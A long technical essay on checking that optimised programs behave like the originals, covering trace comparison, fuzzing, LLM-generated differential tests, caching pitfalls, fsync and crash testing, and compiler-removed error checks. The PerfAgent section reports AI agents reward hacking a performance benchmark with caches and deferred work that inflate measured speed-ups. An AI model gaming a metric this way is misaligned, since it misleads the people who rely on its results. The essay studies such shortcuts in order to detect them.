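In *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor*, Cadar, Pina and Regehr (2015) show that comparing two builds as they run can work well when only the compiler differs. They used a doctored version of `sudo`, the program that lets authorised users run commands as an administrator. Because of a compiler bug, the Clang 3.3 build gave administrator rights to anyone, while the GCC build behaved correctly. They ran both builds under a system called Varan. When the Clang build tried to start the forbidden command and the GCC build tried to print a refusal, Varan stopped both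 before the command ran.

A compiler usually preserves the sequence of system calls, but a person optimising a program often changes it on purpose. Suppose the old version writes 1,000 log lines of 40 bytes with 1,000 calls, and the new version collects them and writes all 40,000 bytes with one call. The file is the same, but the new trace has 999 fewer calls. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* traces a Python program that looks for a library in several wrong folders before finding it. Putting the right folder first would be another harmless change, which would save time and remove the failed calls from the trace.

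The harness should therefore compare the effects of the calls. For each file, it can join consecutive writes into one string of bytes and compare the strings. It can ignore calls that only manage memory or read the clock. It must preserve the order of externally visible events. For example, a payment record may have to reach the disk before the customer gets a confirmation. It must also keep writes separate when a network protocol sends each one as its own message.

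Joining writes also hides differences in the output left after a crash. If the program crashes halfway through, the old version leaves 500 log lines and the new version leaves none. The list of behaviour to preserve has to include whether that difference matters.

Pina, Grumberg and colleagues keep the raw traces but write rules for harmless differences (*A DSL Approach to Reconcile Equivalent Divergent Program Executions*). They ran six pairs of releases of Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. One release had moved a clock reading, and another had changed the order in which it registered its signal handlers. The releases in the most distant pair were 730 code changes apart. Seven rules, plus six more that ignored the log files, covered all six pairs. They could write the rules by comparing two traces side by side.

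One of those rules shows how easily an exception can become too broad. A newer Redis release sent longer messages because its protocol had changed, so the rule accepts a write of a different length. As printed, it sets no condition on the destination or the contents, so it would also accept a wrong reply. That may be acceptable for Pina and colleagues, who want a service to keep running through an update, but a test harness should name the file and compare the bytes.

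Threads make raw traces harder to use. *Multi-Variant Execution of Parallel Programs* (2016) reports that scheduling alone often makes the system calls differ between identical copies of a multi-threaded program.

### Where the inputs come from

Existing tests are the natural place to start because they already contain valid inputs. The harness can reuse these inputs and ignore the tests' assertions, since it compares the two versions directly.

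A program's existing tests also miss many faulty rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six older AI models, including GPT-4o, to rewrite short Python programs. Half of the requests were to make the code faster and half were to simplify it. After removing rewrites that timed out or didn't compile, they ran each of the remaining 3,538 on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. On at least one input, 933 rewrites (26%) gave a different output from the original, and 202 of those had passed all the tests that came with the program. If the rewrites that matched on every generated input also passed those tests, about 7% of the rewrites that the tests accepted were wrong. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the tests more thorough. In the dataset with the most tests,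 about 21 per program, the tests missed as large a share of the faulty rewrites as in the dataset with three per program.

Dristi and Dwyer generated their inputs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically produced inputs. He and colleagues point out that purely random inputs tend to take the same common paths. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, then keeps and varies the inputs that reach new code.

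A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but most functions need more structured input. If it chose the token for `total_payments` at random, nearly every call would end at the first check. The harness therefore needs a generator that turns bytes into a mostly valid payments file and usually supplies the right token. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) has an AI model write this generator, checks it on 100 random byte sequences and sends any errors back for repair. By default, it then tries up to 1,000 different inputs within 60 seconds. It detected differences in 92% of the pairs of independently written programs that the benchmarks' tests had shown to be different.

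DIFUZZI would still miss several of the faults in `total_payments`. It compares only return values and standard output, and its developers leave file writes and changes to global state for future work. If both versions fail, it counts them as agreeing even when the errors differ. It also checks its generators by whether the original program accepts their inputs. Of 459,000 inputs, only 8 made the original fail. Dristi and Dwyer present this as a sign of quality, but it means the tool hardly tests error handling. A parser that counts damaged lines as zero could easily pass. A generator for an optimised function should deliberately damage some of its inputs, perhaps one in five.

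Existing tests and fuzzing can both spend most of their time on unchanged code. Change-directed generation starts from the edited lines. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) gives an AI model the edited code and prompts it for tests that expose a difference in behaviour. If the edit is in an internal function, the tool traces the calls back to a public function that reaches it, and tells the model how to import and call that public function. The model writes 20 tests, and the tool sends back any errors for the model to fix.

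The tool then measures which edited lines the tests have run. A line that the developer deleted exists only in the old version and an added line only in the new one, so Hu and colleagues count both:

union coverage = (edited lines run in old + edited lines run in new) / (edited lines in old + edited lines in new)

If a change deletes 4 lines and adds 6, a test that runs 3 of the deleted lines and 5 of the added ones has a union coverage of 80%. When lines remain uncovered, the model gets the test that came closest, with the missing lines marked, and tries again.

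DiffTestGen reports a difference if only one version fails, if both fail with different types of error, or if both finish with different outputs. It strips out incidental details such as timestamps. It also runs every test a second time on both versions and discards any test whose result changes.

Hu and colleagues tested DiffTestGen on 463 code changes from four Python projects, using GPT-5 mini as the model. It exposed a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of them, with an average union coverage of 90.7%. Developers usually intend a change to alter behaviour, so the 78.2% is not an error rate. In a direct comparison on 439 of the changes, DiffTestGen succeeded on 350 and Testora, an earlier tool, on 251. Letting Testora write more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen raised its count only to 277. Telling the model how to reach the edited function alone raised Testora's count to 330,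 so reaching the right code mattered far more than the number of tests. DiffTestGen took about 16 minutes and cost about 4 cents per change.

In 70 of the changes, only DiffTestGen found a difference. An AI classifier flagged seven of these as possible regressions, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five. Checking a pure optimisation is easier, because any difference outside the agreed list is a fault, but the tests must still print or check side effects such as the log.

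### What n matching runs show

Suppose the harness has run both versions on n random inputs and found no difference. Let p be the share of all such inputs on which the versions differ. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all n runs match is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

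p ≈ 3/n

If all n runs match, the versions differ on fewer than about 3 in n inputs, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 matching runs, the limit is 0.3%, so if a service handles a million calls a day, the versions could still differ on 3,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million matching runs.

The limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the generator never produces a damaged line, a billion matching runs still don't test how the code handles damaged files. If one real file in 10,000 has a damaged line, a random sample of 1,000 real files has about a 90% chance of containing none. It is more efficient to test 1,000 tidy files, 1,000 damaged ones and 1,000 with three-decimal amounts, and to calculate a separate limit for each group.

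The calculation also covers only the channels that the harness records. It doesn't apply to a coverage-guided fuzzer, which chooses each input based on earlier ones. A fuzzer will often find a rare fault much sooner than random sampling, but you can't calculate a failure rate from the number of inputs it has tried.

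## Testing side effects and hidden state

Even if the original and optimised code match on a million single calls, the optimised code may still have a fault that appears only after an earlier call or a power failure. Optimisations often introduce such faults because many save time by changing when a program does its work or where it keeps the results. Four kinds of change are common, and all of them can leave a single call's return value unchanged.

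| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Storing results between calls | Keep the parsed contents of each payments file in memory | A later call returns outdated or altered data |
| Postponing work | Read the file only when the caller first uses the amounts | The file may have changed or disappeared by then |
| Changing an argument in place | Sort the caller's list instead of a copy | The caller's own data changes |
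| Merging, reordering or dropping writes | Force the log to disk once a minute instead of after every payment | A power failure loses or garbles data |

### A cached list that callers can change

Suppose the payments program has another function that returns the amounts in a file as a list, and a developer adds a cache so that it parses each file only once:

```python
def amounts(path):
    with open(path) as f:
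        return [Decimal(line) for line in f]

cache = {}

def amounts_cached(path):
    if path not in cache:
        cache[path] = amounts(path)
    return cache[path]
```

For a file that holds 12.50 and 7.25, both functions return the same list. Now one caller adds a bank fee to its list, and another part of the program asks for the same file:

```python
first = amounts_cached("june.txt")     # 12.50, 7.25
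first.append(Decimal("0.30"))
second = amounts_cached("june.txt")    # 12.50, 7.25, 0.30
```

`first`, `second` and the cache entry all refer to the same list, a situation programmers call aliasing. The second caller calculates a total of 20.05 instead of 19.75, although the file hasn't changed. The original function built a new list on every call, so the first caller couldn't affect the second. The cache can also go stale. If someone adds a payment to `june.txt`, the function keeps returning the old list.

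Comparing single calls can't reveal either fault. The `observe` harness has a further problem, because it creates a new folder for every run. The path is therefore always new, and the line that returns a stored list never runs on anything but a fresh entry. To test a cache, the harness has to call the function several times on the same path and change things in between:

```python
def run(function, steps):
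    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as folder:
        path = os.path.join(folder, "payments.txt")
        Path(path).write_text("12.50\n7.25\n")
        results, record = [], []
        for step in steps:
            if step == "call":
                results.append(function(path))
            elif step == "append":
                results[-1].append(Decimal("0.30"))
            elif step == "edit file":
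                Path(path).write_text("5.00\n")
            record.append(repr(results))
        return record
```

The harness runs the same steps on both versions and compares the records. If every sequence starts with a call, there are three two-step sequences, and none of them exposes a fault. Three of the nine three-step sequences do: call, append, call; call, edit file, call; and call, call, append. The last one exposes a fault because `run` records every list returned so far, so the records show when a change to the newest list also alters an older one. There are only 243 six-step sequences, so the harness can try them all. With more kinds of step, it would have to choose sequences at random and shrink any that fail.

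Returning `list(cache[path])` fixes the aliasing by giving each caller a separate copy. Copying a list of amounts takes far less time than parsing the file. A simple copy is enough here because `Decimal` objects can't change, but a list of lists would need a deep copy, which might take as much time as the cache saves. The function can fix the staleness by storing the file's size and modification time with each entry and reading the file again if either has changed. It would still miss an edit that keeps the size the same and happens within the resolution of the timestamp.

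### Arguments that share data

Aliasing can also happen between arguments. The following rewrite avoids building a new list by changing `a` in place:

```python
def subtract_first(a, b):
    return [x - b[0] for x in a]

def subtract_first_fast(a, b):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        a[i] -= b[0]
    return a
```

Given two separate lists that each hold 5 and 7, both versions return [0, 2]. If a caller passes the same list for `a` and `b`, the original returns [0, 2], but the rewrite returns [0, 7] because it overwrites `b[0]` with zero before it reaches the second item. Flash's overlapping memory copy failed in much the same way.

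Comparing the arguments after the call shows that the rewrite changes `a`. The developer may accept that because no caller uses `a` again, and still miss that the result is wrong when the two arguments share a list. A harness that copies each argument separately can't catch this error, because it turns one shared list into two. In Python, `copy.deepcopy((a, b))` copies the arguments together and preserves the sharing, but this only helps if the test inputs include shared arguments.

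Comparing an object's internal fields is often too strict. An optimised version that postpones work may store a pending instruction where the original stored a finished result, and both can be correct. A better test calls the object's public methods after each step and compares what they return. Reading the object can trigger the postponed work, though, so the harness should also run some sequences that read the object only at the end.

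### Caches that speed up only the benchmark

Benchmarks usually time the same call many times, which makes caching look better than it is. Suppose a calculation takes 100 milliseconds and a cache lookup takes 0.1. Over 100 timed calls, the first takes 100 milliseconds and the other 99 take 9.9 in total. The measured average falls to 1.1 milliseconds, a 91-fold speed-up, although the calculation itself is no faster.

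Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, found that AI agents often exploit this. They used SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. Their simplest agent, based on GPT-5.1, submitted a patch, received the measured time and tried again, up to five times. On 62 tasks it produced a correct patch that reached at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. An automatic detector, which relied mainly on an AI judge, flagged 18 of the 62 patches as reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

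Of the 18 flagged patches, 14 stored results or other state between calls. SWE-fficiency starts a new Python process for each evaluation, which clears any cache left by an earlier one, but then times the workload repeatedly inside that process. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment, timing only the first run. The number of flagged patches fell from 18 to 3, while the number of successful patches that the detector accepted went from 44 to 46. So the repeated timing had led to most of the flagged patches, but most of the agent's successes did not depend on it. Timing a single run is noisier, but the noise averaged less than 3% of the running time.

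Nine of the caches were in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. One agent patch stored the result of `dropna`, which returns a table without the rows that have missing values. The benchmark called `dropna` repeatedly on one unchanged table. In ordinary use, people edit tables between calls, so the cache is safe only if every kind of edit clears it. A short test can call `dropna`, blank out a cell and call `dropna` again.

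Another patch cached the union of two pandas indexes, which hold the labels of a table's rows or columns. That is safer, because the labels in an index can't change. But an index also has a name, which can change, and the name of the union depends on the names of both inputs. A test that renames an index between two calls would show whether the cache returns a union with the wrong name.

In matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent postponed work instead of storing results. The method `Affine2D.rotate` rotates a matrix that matplotlib uses to position shapes. The agent's version only updated a stored angle and left the matrix alone until another method needed it. The benchmark never called such a method, so the matrix was never rotated. A program that draws the shape would still have to do that work. Postponing it could help a program that rotates a shape many times before drawing it, but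 a fair benchmark has to include the time taken to read the matrix at the end.

The detector also flagged a shortcut in xarray, a library for labelled arrays. When printing a very large array, the agent's version formatted only the first and last rows. The project's tests didn't catch this because the shortcut applied only to arrays as large as the benchmark's. Equivalence tests therefore need some benchmark-sized inputs, even if they are slow to run.

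### When a cache is a legitimate improvement

*SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) includes memoisation, which stores a function's results and looks them up by argument, in its review of common source-code optimisations. Deng and colleagues reviewed every flagged patch by hand but acknowledge that an AI judge may flag legitimate shortcuts. Whether a cache belongs in a program depends on how the program will use it, which the judge can't learn from the patch alone.

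For a cache to be worth having, real programs must repeat calls often enough to pay for the lookups. If the calculation takes time t, each lookup (including any copying) takes c, and a share h of calls finds a stored result, the average time per call is

c + (1 − h) × t

This is less than t only if h is greater than c/t. With t = 10 milliseconds and c = 0.1 milliseconds, the cache saves time once more than 1% of calls find a stored result. If t is only 0.2 milliseconds, more than half the calls must find one. Timing only the first run would miss the benefit of a good cache, and timing a loop makes a useless cache look useful. The best test is to replay a recorded day of real calls in their original order and report the first-call time separately.

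A cache also uses memory. If the parsed list for each payments file takes 1 MB, an unlimited cache holds 10 GB after 10,000 different files, whereas a cache limited to the latest 100 files stops growing at about 100 MB. To check whether memory use keeps growing, the harness can call the function on thousands of different inputs and record the program's memory use every few hundred calls. Repeating one input, as a benchmark does, would show no growth.

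A cache stored on an object normally disappears with the object, but one in a global variable lasts until the process ends unless the program clears it. Ma and colleagues found that AI models tended to add global caches and special-case shortcuts, while experts wrote smaller changes that made the underlying computation more efficient. The models' patches gave large speed-ups only when the conditions for their shortcuts held.

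### Removing a forced write to disk

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory and copies it to disk later. The system call `fsync` makes the program wait until the file's data has reached the disk. *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) describes a test that wrote 250 MB to one file, added a single byte to another and called `fsync` on the second. On ext3, a Linux file system, the call took about four seconds because the system wrote the large file to disk first. With the files on separate partitions, it took 40 milliseconds.

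Removing an `fsync` is therefore an easy way to make a program faster, and it doesn't change any result while the machine keeps running. Reading the file back returns the right contents because the operating system supplies them from memory. Killing the program doesn't expose the difference either, since the operating system still has the data and will write it later. The data is lost only if the power fails or the whole system crashes before that write.

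A missing `fsync` can go unnoticed even in a database. *reBonsaiDb performance update* describes how the developer of BonsaiDb benchmarked it without realising that it never called `fsync`. When he added the call, he saw less slowdown than he expected, because his benchmarks ran on an in-memory file system, where `fsync` has no effect. On a real disk, the slowdown was so large that he wondered whether to continue the project. Test containers often use in-memory file systems too, so it helps to check where the harness puts its temporary folder.

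Some systems rely on copies on other machines instead. MariaDB Galera Cluster keeps a database on several servers, and its documentation recommended letting servers confirm a transaction before forcing it to disk, because a server that loses data can recover it from another. Kingsbury (2026) tested this in *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* by crashing all three servers in a cluster at about the same time. In one minute-long run, the cluster lost nine values it had confirmed as saved. Forcing each transaction to disk made such losses much rarer, but the cluster still occasionally lost data when crashes coincided with network failures.

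Giving up some durability for speed can be reasonable if users know about it. The messaging system NATS has a setting for how often it forces messages to disk, which Synadia, the company behind it, describes as a choice between performance and durability. If developers reduce durability in an optimisation without telling users, the users can't make that choice. The list of behaviour to preserve should therefore include what must survive a power failure, such as "every payment that the program has confirmed".

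A list worded like that still allows faster code. If each `fsync` takes 5 milliseconds, 100 payments with one `fsync` each take half a second. A new version can write all 100, call `fsync` once and then confirm them, so it waits only about 5 milliseconds and loses no confirmed payment. If it confirms them before the `fsync`, the file and the confirmations look the same, but a power failure between the confirmations and the `fsync` can lose all 100 payments. The harness can catch this by checking that the `fsync` comes before the confirmations.

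### Simulating power failures

The order in which data reaches the disk matters as well. The function below replaces a file so that a reader should find either the complete old text or the complete new text:

```python
def save(path, text):
    with open(path + ".tmp", "w") as f:
        f.write(text)
        f.flush()
        os.fsync(f.fileno())
    os.replace(path + ".tmp", path)
    folder = os.open(os.path.dirname(path), os.O_RDONLY)
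    os.fsync(folder)
    os.close(folder)
```

Without the `fsync` on the temporary file, the new name may reach the disk before the text does. A power failure at that point may leave the file empty or incomplete, with the old version gone. Without the `fsync` on the folder, the rename may not survive a power failure, so the old text can reappear after `save` has returned. Deleting either call makes `save` faster, and every ordinary test still passes.

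Crash-consistency testing checks what a program finds when it restarts after such a failure. ALICE, a tool that Pillai and colleagues built, does this without cutting the power. The tester supplies a starting set of files, a workload and a checker script that tests whether the data is acceptable. ALICE records the workload's system calls and splits each one into smaller steps, such as writing one block or changing a file's recorded size. It uses a model of the file system to determine which steps must reach the disk before others. It then builds many of the states that a crash could leave behind by stopping after each call in turn, leaving a call half finished, or leaving out one call but including a later one. It runs the checker on each state.

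For GDBM, a simple database, the workload stores one value, issues a command to force it to disk and prints "Done". If the crash comes after "Done", the checker requires the value to be there. If it comes earlier, the database must either be empty or contain only that value.

Pillai and colleagues tested 11 widely used programs, including PostgreSQL and the version-control system Git, and found 60 vulnerabilities where a program relied on behaviour that a file system may not provide. Of these, 27 involved the order in which changes reached the disk, and 12 could lose data that users would expect to be safe. Only two programs lost data because they never called `fsync` on a file, but six left out a needed call on a folder. Their developers had evidently thought about power failures and still missed a step, so someone who removes an `fsync` that looks redundant could easily make the same mistake.

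The total of 60 vulnerabilities is pessimistic, because the model allowed crash outcomes that current file systems prevent, and some of the programs came with no guarantee of surviving a crash. With models of real file systems, ALICE found 31 vulnerabilities on btrfs, 17 on ext4 and 10 on ext3 in its safest mode. A program that survives every simulated crash on one file system may therefore fail on another.

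The number of possible crash states grows quickly with the number of writes. Two writes to different files can leave four states, since each may or may not have reached the disk, and 20 such writes can leave about a million. *Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing* (Gu, Neal and colleagues, 2025) presents Pathfinder, a tool that tests only a sample of these states. For programs that use ordinary system calls, it groups the calls by the function that made them and tests representative examples, assuming that calls from the same function share the same bugs. On such programs, it found four times as many bugs as ALICE in two hours. Across eight systems, it found 18 bugs, seven of them new.

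Gu and colleagues describe a known bug in RocksDB, a database that other programs build on. RocksDB replaces one of its important files much as `save` does, but on a rare path through the code it skipped the `fsync` on the folder. An ordinary test of the function would probably never take that path, and a crash test that did would still have to stop at the right moment to catch the bug.

LazyFS is probably more convenient for comparing an old and a new version, because it needs no changes to the program. *When Amnesia Strikes* (Ramos, Azevedo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a file system that holds written data in its own memory until the program calls `fsync`. On command, it discards data that the program hasn't forced to disk or saves only part of a write. For example, if an 8 KB write covers two 4 KB pages, LazyFS can save the second page but lose the first. Ramos and colleagues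 used it to find eight new bugs in seven systems, and the developers of the databases etcd and MongoDB have added it to their tests.

The old and new versions may make different system calls, so the tester should trigger each simulated crash at an event they share, such as the confirmation of the tenth payment. After each crash, the harness restarts the program and records what data it recovers. The two versions don't have to recover the same data, since an unconfirmed eleventh payment may or may not have reached the disk. But if the old version always recovers the ten confirmed payments and the new one sometimes recovers only nine, the optimisation has changed the program's behaviour.

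## Testing errors and failure paths

A single operation can fail while the program keeps running, for example when a file contains a damaged line, the disk fills up, or a server refuses a connection. Ordinary tests run little of the code that handles such failures, so an optimisation can change its behaviour without anyone noticing.

The first function below adds a list of payments to a file. The second saves one pass over the list by checking each amount just before writing it:

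```python
def add_payments(path, amounts):
    for a in amounts:
        if a <= 0:
            raise ValueError(f"bad amount: {a}")
    with open(path, "a") as f:
        for a in amounts:
            f.write(f"{a}\n")

def add_payments_fast(path, amounts):
    with open(path, "a") as f:
        for a in amounts:
            if a <= 0:
                raise ValueError(f"bad amount: {a}")
            f.write(f"{a}\n")
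```

Both versions raise the same `ValueError` with the same message when given the amounts 12.50, 7.25 and −3. The original writes nothing before the error, but the faster version has already added 12.50 and 7.25 to the file. If the caller corrects the last amount to 3.00 and tries again, the payments in the faster version's file add up to 42.50 instead of 22.75.

An optimisation can change a failure in several other ways:

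| What can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the call fails | The new version skips a payment of −3 and reports success |
| Which inputs make it fail | The test `a <= 0` becomes `a < 0`, so a payment of zero gets through |
| The type or message of the error | The new version reads amounts with `float`, which raises `ValueError` on an unreadable line, where `Decimal` raises `InvalidOperation` |
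| How early it fails | The new version opens the file only when the caller asks for the first amount |
| What it has done by then | The new version has written two of the three payments |

### When two exceptions count as the same

Python chooses an exception handler by the exception's class. `InvalidOperation` is a kind of `ArithmeticError`, so a caller that catches `ArithmeticError` handles the original code's `InvalidOperation` but not the `ValueError` from `float`. Replacing a general exception with a more specific one is usually safer. A handler for `OSError` also catches `FileNotFoundError`, but a caller with a separate handler for `FileNotFoundError` would now run that handler instead. A developer should therefore read the callers' handlers before accepting a different exception type.

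The `observe` harness records only the exception's class name, which isn't always enough. Python's `json` module and the separate simplejson library each define a `JSONDecodeError`, and a handler for one doesn't catch the other. If a developer swaps the two parsers, the records will match even though callers' handlers have stopped working. Recording the module name as well exposes the difference. For an `OSError`, the harness should also record the error number, because a full disk and a faulty disk can raise the same exception type.

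The harness also needs to record which step failed. Suppose a developer turns the function `amounts` into a generator, which produces one amount at a time and doesn't open the file until the caller asks for the first. A caller may have written:

```python
try:
    payments = amounts("june.txt")
except FileNotFoundError:
    payments = []
for p in payments:
    process(p)
```

If the file is missing, the original version of `amounts` raises an error inside the caller's `try` block, and the caller continues with an empty list. The generator version raises the same error later, in the `for` loop, where nothing catches it. A test that calls `list(amounts(path))` doesn't detect this difference because it calls the function and iterates over the result in one expression, so it records the same exception for both versions.

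### Checks that compilers delete

Compilers can change failures too, and in C they may delete an error check altogether. A well-known case comes from the Linux kernel's TUN driver, which lets ordinary programs send and receive network packets. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, analyse the faulty function, which in outline works like this:

```c
unsigned int poll_device(struct tun_struct *tun)
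{
    struct sock *socket = tun->sk;  /* reads through the pointer */
    if (tun == NULL)                /* checks the pointer too late */
        return POLLERR;
    /* the rest uses the pointer to decide where to write */
}
```

The programmer meant to return an error if `tun` was a null pointer, but the code reads `tun->sk` before the check. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so the compiler GCC may assume that `tun` isn't null, and it removes the check as redundant.

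Miller (2009), in *Re*, a reply on the kernel's mailing list, quoted a program that triggered the bug in a few lines of code. The program opened the device `/dev/net/tun` and then polled it (checked whether it was ready).

Normally the kernel blocks access to the memory page at address zero, where a null pointer points. Reading `tun->sk` then fails, and the kernel ends the process before it reaches the check. A test with a null pointer therefore crashes in the same way whether or not the compiler has deleted the check.

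The two builds differ if an attacker first makes that page accessible and fills it with chosen data. The read then succeeds, and the function returns an error if the check is in place. Without the check, it continues and writes to an address that the attacker can influence. According to MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), the entry for this bug in the public register of security flaws, local users could gain extra privileges on Linux 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 if the kernel was built without the GCC option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, which makes GCC keep such checks. Kernel developers later adopted the option as a safeguard, but they also needed to fix the code so that the read comes after the check.

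Wang and colleagues built a tool called STACK to find what they call unstable code, which a compiler can discard only by assuming that undefined behaviour never happens. For each piece of code, STACK uses a constraint solver to answer two questions:

1. Can any input reach this code?
2. Can any input reach it without triggering undefined behaviour?

If no input can reach the code, removing it is harmless, and STACK gives no warning. It warns when some input can reach the code but every such input causes undefined behaviour. In the TUN driver, the program reaches `return POLLERR` only if `tun` is null, but it avoids undefined behaviour only if `tun` is not null, so no value of `tun` satisfies both conditions.

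STACK also checks for comparisons that a compiler could simplify in the same way. The video library FFmpeg used `data + size < data` to detect a size so large that the address wrapped around. Because C leaves pointer overflow undefined, GCC and Clang reduced the test to `size < 0`, which lets a large positive size through.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, Wang and colleagues used STACK to find 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed, including 32 in the Linux kernel. They also ran it on 8,575 Debian Linux packages containing C or C++ code, and it gave at least one warning in 3,471 of them (40%). Some of these warnings are false alarms, and others concern code that current compilers leave alone.

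STACK's false-alarm rate seems low. It gave 11 warnings for the authentication system Kerberos, and the developers fixed all 11. Of its 68 warnings for the database Postgres, the developers fixed nine after Wang and colleagues showed how to crash the server. Another 29 involved checks that two commercial compilers already discarded, and 26 involved code that was harmless with the compilers of the time but could fail with future ones. Only four involved redundant checks. STACK misses some bugs because it analyses one function at a time, to handle large programs, and doesn't model every kind of undefined behaviour. It found seven of ten known examples from real systems.

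An earlier test had missed one of the Postgres bugs. The code divided two 64-bit integers and checked for overflow afterwards. Overflow occurs only for −2⁶³ / −1, because the correct answer, 2⁶³, is one too large to store. The developers had tried this division in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues believe they tested on a 32-bit processor, where a library routine returns −2⁶³ without an error. On a 64-bit x86 processor, the division instruction stops the program before it reaches the check, so a single database query could crash the server.

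Tests of error checks should therefore run on every type of processor that users have, with inputs at the limits of each number type. Comparing an optimised build with an unoptimised one isn't enough, because some of the compilers Wang and colleagues tried discarded such checks even at the lowest optimisation level. It's better to run the tests again with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, a compiler feature that adds a check to each operation that could have undefined behaviour. It reports a problem only if a test input triggers one.

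### Removing a check only after a proof

The checks that such tools add, and the array-bounds checks built into languages like Swift and Rust, slow programs down. Developers can turn them off, but then the program no longer detects the errors. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) presents a tool called ODeSSy that removes a check only after proving it can never fail.

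Suppose a loop runs t from 16 to 63 and reads item t − 16 of an array with 64 items. The index always lies between 0 and 47, so the bounds check is unnecessary. A conventional compiler may still keep the check, because one analysis knows the range of the index, another knows the length of the array, and neither combines the two facts. ODeSSy collects the facts and asks a solver whether the program could reach the check in a state that makes it fail:

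facts about the program at this point AND the check fails

If no state satisfies this formula, ODeSSy removes the check. If the solver finds one or runs out of time, the check stays.

Some checks are needed only for unrealistic inputs. In a compression program written in Julia, the loop tests `i + len <= n` before reading an array of length n. If n were close to 2⁶³, the sum could overflow to a negative number and pass the test, so the bounds check is still needed. ODeSSy makes a second copy of the loop without the checks and runs it only if 0 < n < 2⁶², a condition met by every array that fits in a real computer. Otherwise, the original loop runs.

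Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha tested ODeSSy on 17 programs in C, Swift, Rust and Julia. It removed between 4% and 100% of the checks that ordinary optimisation had left. Seven programs became more than 10% faster, and the Julia compressor ran 4.01 times as fast, but four became slower, one by 17%. Removing a check helps most when the check was preventing the compiler from reorganising a frequently run loop. Otherwise, the compiler may make different choices that happen to be worse. For the Julia programs, the researchers applied by hand the changes that the proofs allowed, because Julia's compiler couldn't use ODeSSy's output directly. Compiling took a median of 1.49 times as long in ODeSSy's fast mode and 3.49 times as long in its thorough mode.

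The proof depends on the collected facts being correct. If they contradict each other, no state can satisfy the formula, and the solver will "prove" that any check is unnecessary. In debug mode, ODeSSy therefore repeats each query with the facts alone, leaving out the condition that the check fails. If no state satisfies them, ODeSSy keeps the check.

A developer who removes a check by hand can follow the same method by writing down which earlier code makes the failure impossible and whether it does so for every allowed input. If it does so only for normal inputs, the fast version can run for those while the old code handles the rest.

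### Exceptions that lose their details or their order

HotSpot, the standard Java virtual machine, keeps the type of a frequent exception but may drop its stack trace, the list of calls that led to the error. In OpenJDK's *Hotspot Server JVM performance when handling ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, a developer reported that 100,000 array-index errors took 11.7 seconds in HotSpot's server version and 3.1 seconds in its client version. HotSpot's developers fixed the slowness in 2004. After an exception has occurred a few times, HotSpot may recompile the method to throw a ready-made exception with no stack trace. The change also covers null pointers, division by zero and invalid type conversions, and is on by default.

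Metosin, a software company, gives an example of a log entry with the type `ClassCastException`, an empty message and an empty trace. Handlers that check the exception type still work, but anyone investigating the failure can no longer see where it happened. In a request to OpenJDK, someone called debugging without the traces "extremely difficult" and asked for a way to restore them without restarting the program. Separately, a contributor proposed that OpenJDK prepare a different exception for each compiled method, with at least that method's name and line number.

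A test that triggers each error once gets the full stack trace, so it won't detect traces that go missing after many repeats. If the traces matter, the test has to trigger the same error thousands of times in one process and check both the first and last exceptions. Java's `-XX:-OmitStackTraceInFastThrow` option restores the traces but loses the speed gained by omitting them.

The functional language Haskell allows optimisation to change which error a program reports. If both halves of a sum fail, Java always reports the error from the left half, because it evaluates that half first. In Haskell, `error "a" + error "b"` may raise either error, and the choice may change with the optimisation level. The language defines the sum as having a set of possible errors, {a, b}, and lets the compiler produce either one, so the compiler can evaluate the halves in whichever order is faster. Only code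 that performs input and output can catch the exception, so the results of ordinary functions can't depend on the choice. Programmers who need a fixed order can use `throwIO`, which raises an error at a definite point in a sequence of actions.

For such code, the test harness should accept any error the old version was allowed to raise. The same rule would be unsafe for `total_payments`, which has to check the token first.

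### What REFINE shows about AI-made changes

AI models can also lose error checks when they rewrite code, but the evidence on how often is weak. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve 450 Java files from 15 open-source projects by removing "code smells", patterns such as overlong methods that make code hard to maintain. Only 57.1% of the outputs passed an automatic check for changes to critical calls that assert a condition or signal a failure. On an overall measure, the "complete static preservation proxy", between 81.8% and 90.0% passed, depending on the model.

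More files passed the overall measure than passed the check on assertions and failure calls, so the overall measure can't include that check. A rewrite could therefore fail the check and still count as completely preserved. Other parts of the screening were lenient too. One required a rewrite to keep only 85% of the original methods.

The 57.1% is also hard to interpret. Waseem and colleagues don't define the check beyond its name or give an example of a lost call. Exactly 257 of 450 outputs passed for each of the three models, although the models differed on every other type of preservation. When the researchers gave the same models a simple direct prompt on 150 of the files, every output passed the check on assertions and failure calls, but none passed the overall measure. Such extreme results suggest that the figures depend partly on how the tool measured them. The researchers also didn't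 compile the rewritten files within their projects or run the projects' tests, so the study doesn't show how many rewrites behaved differently.

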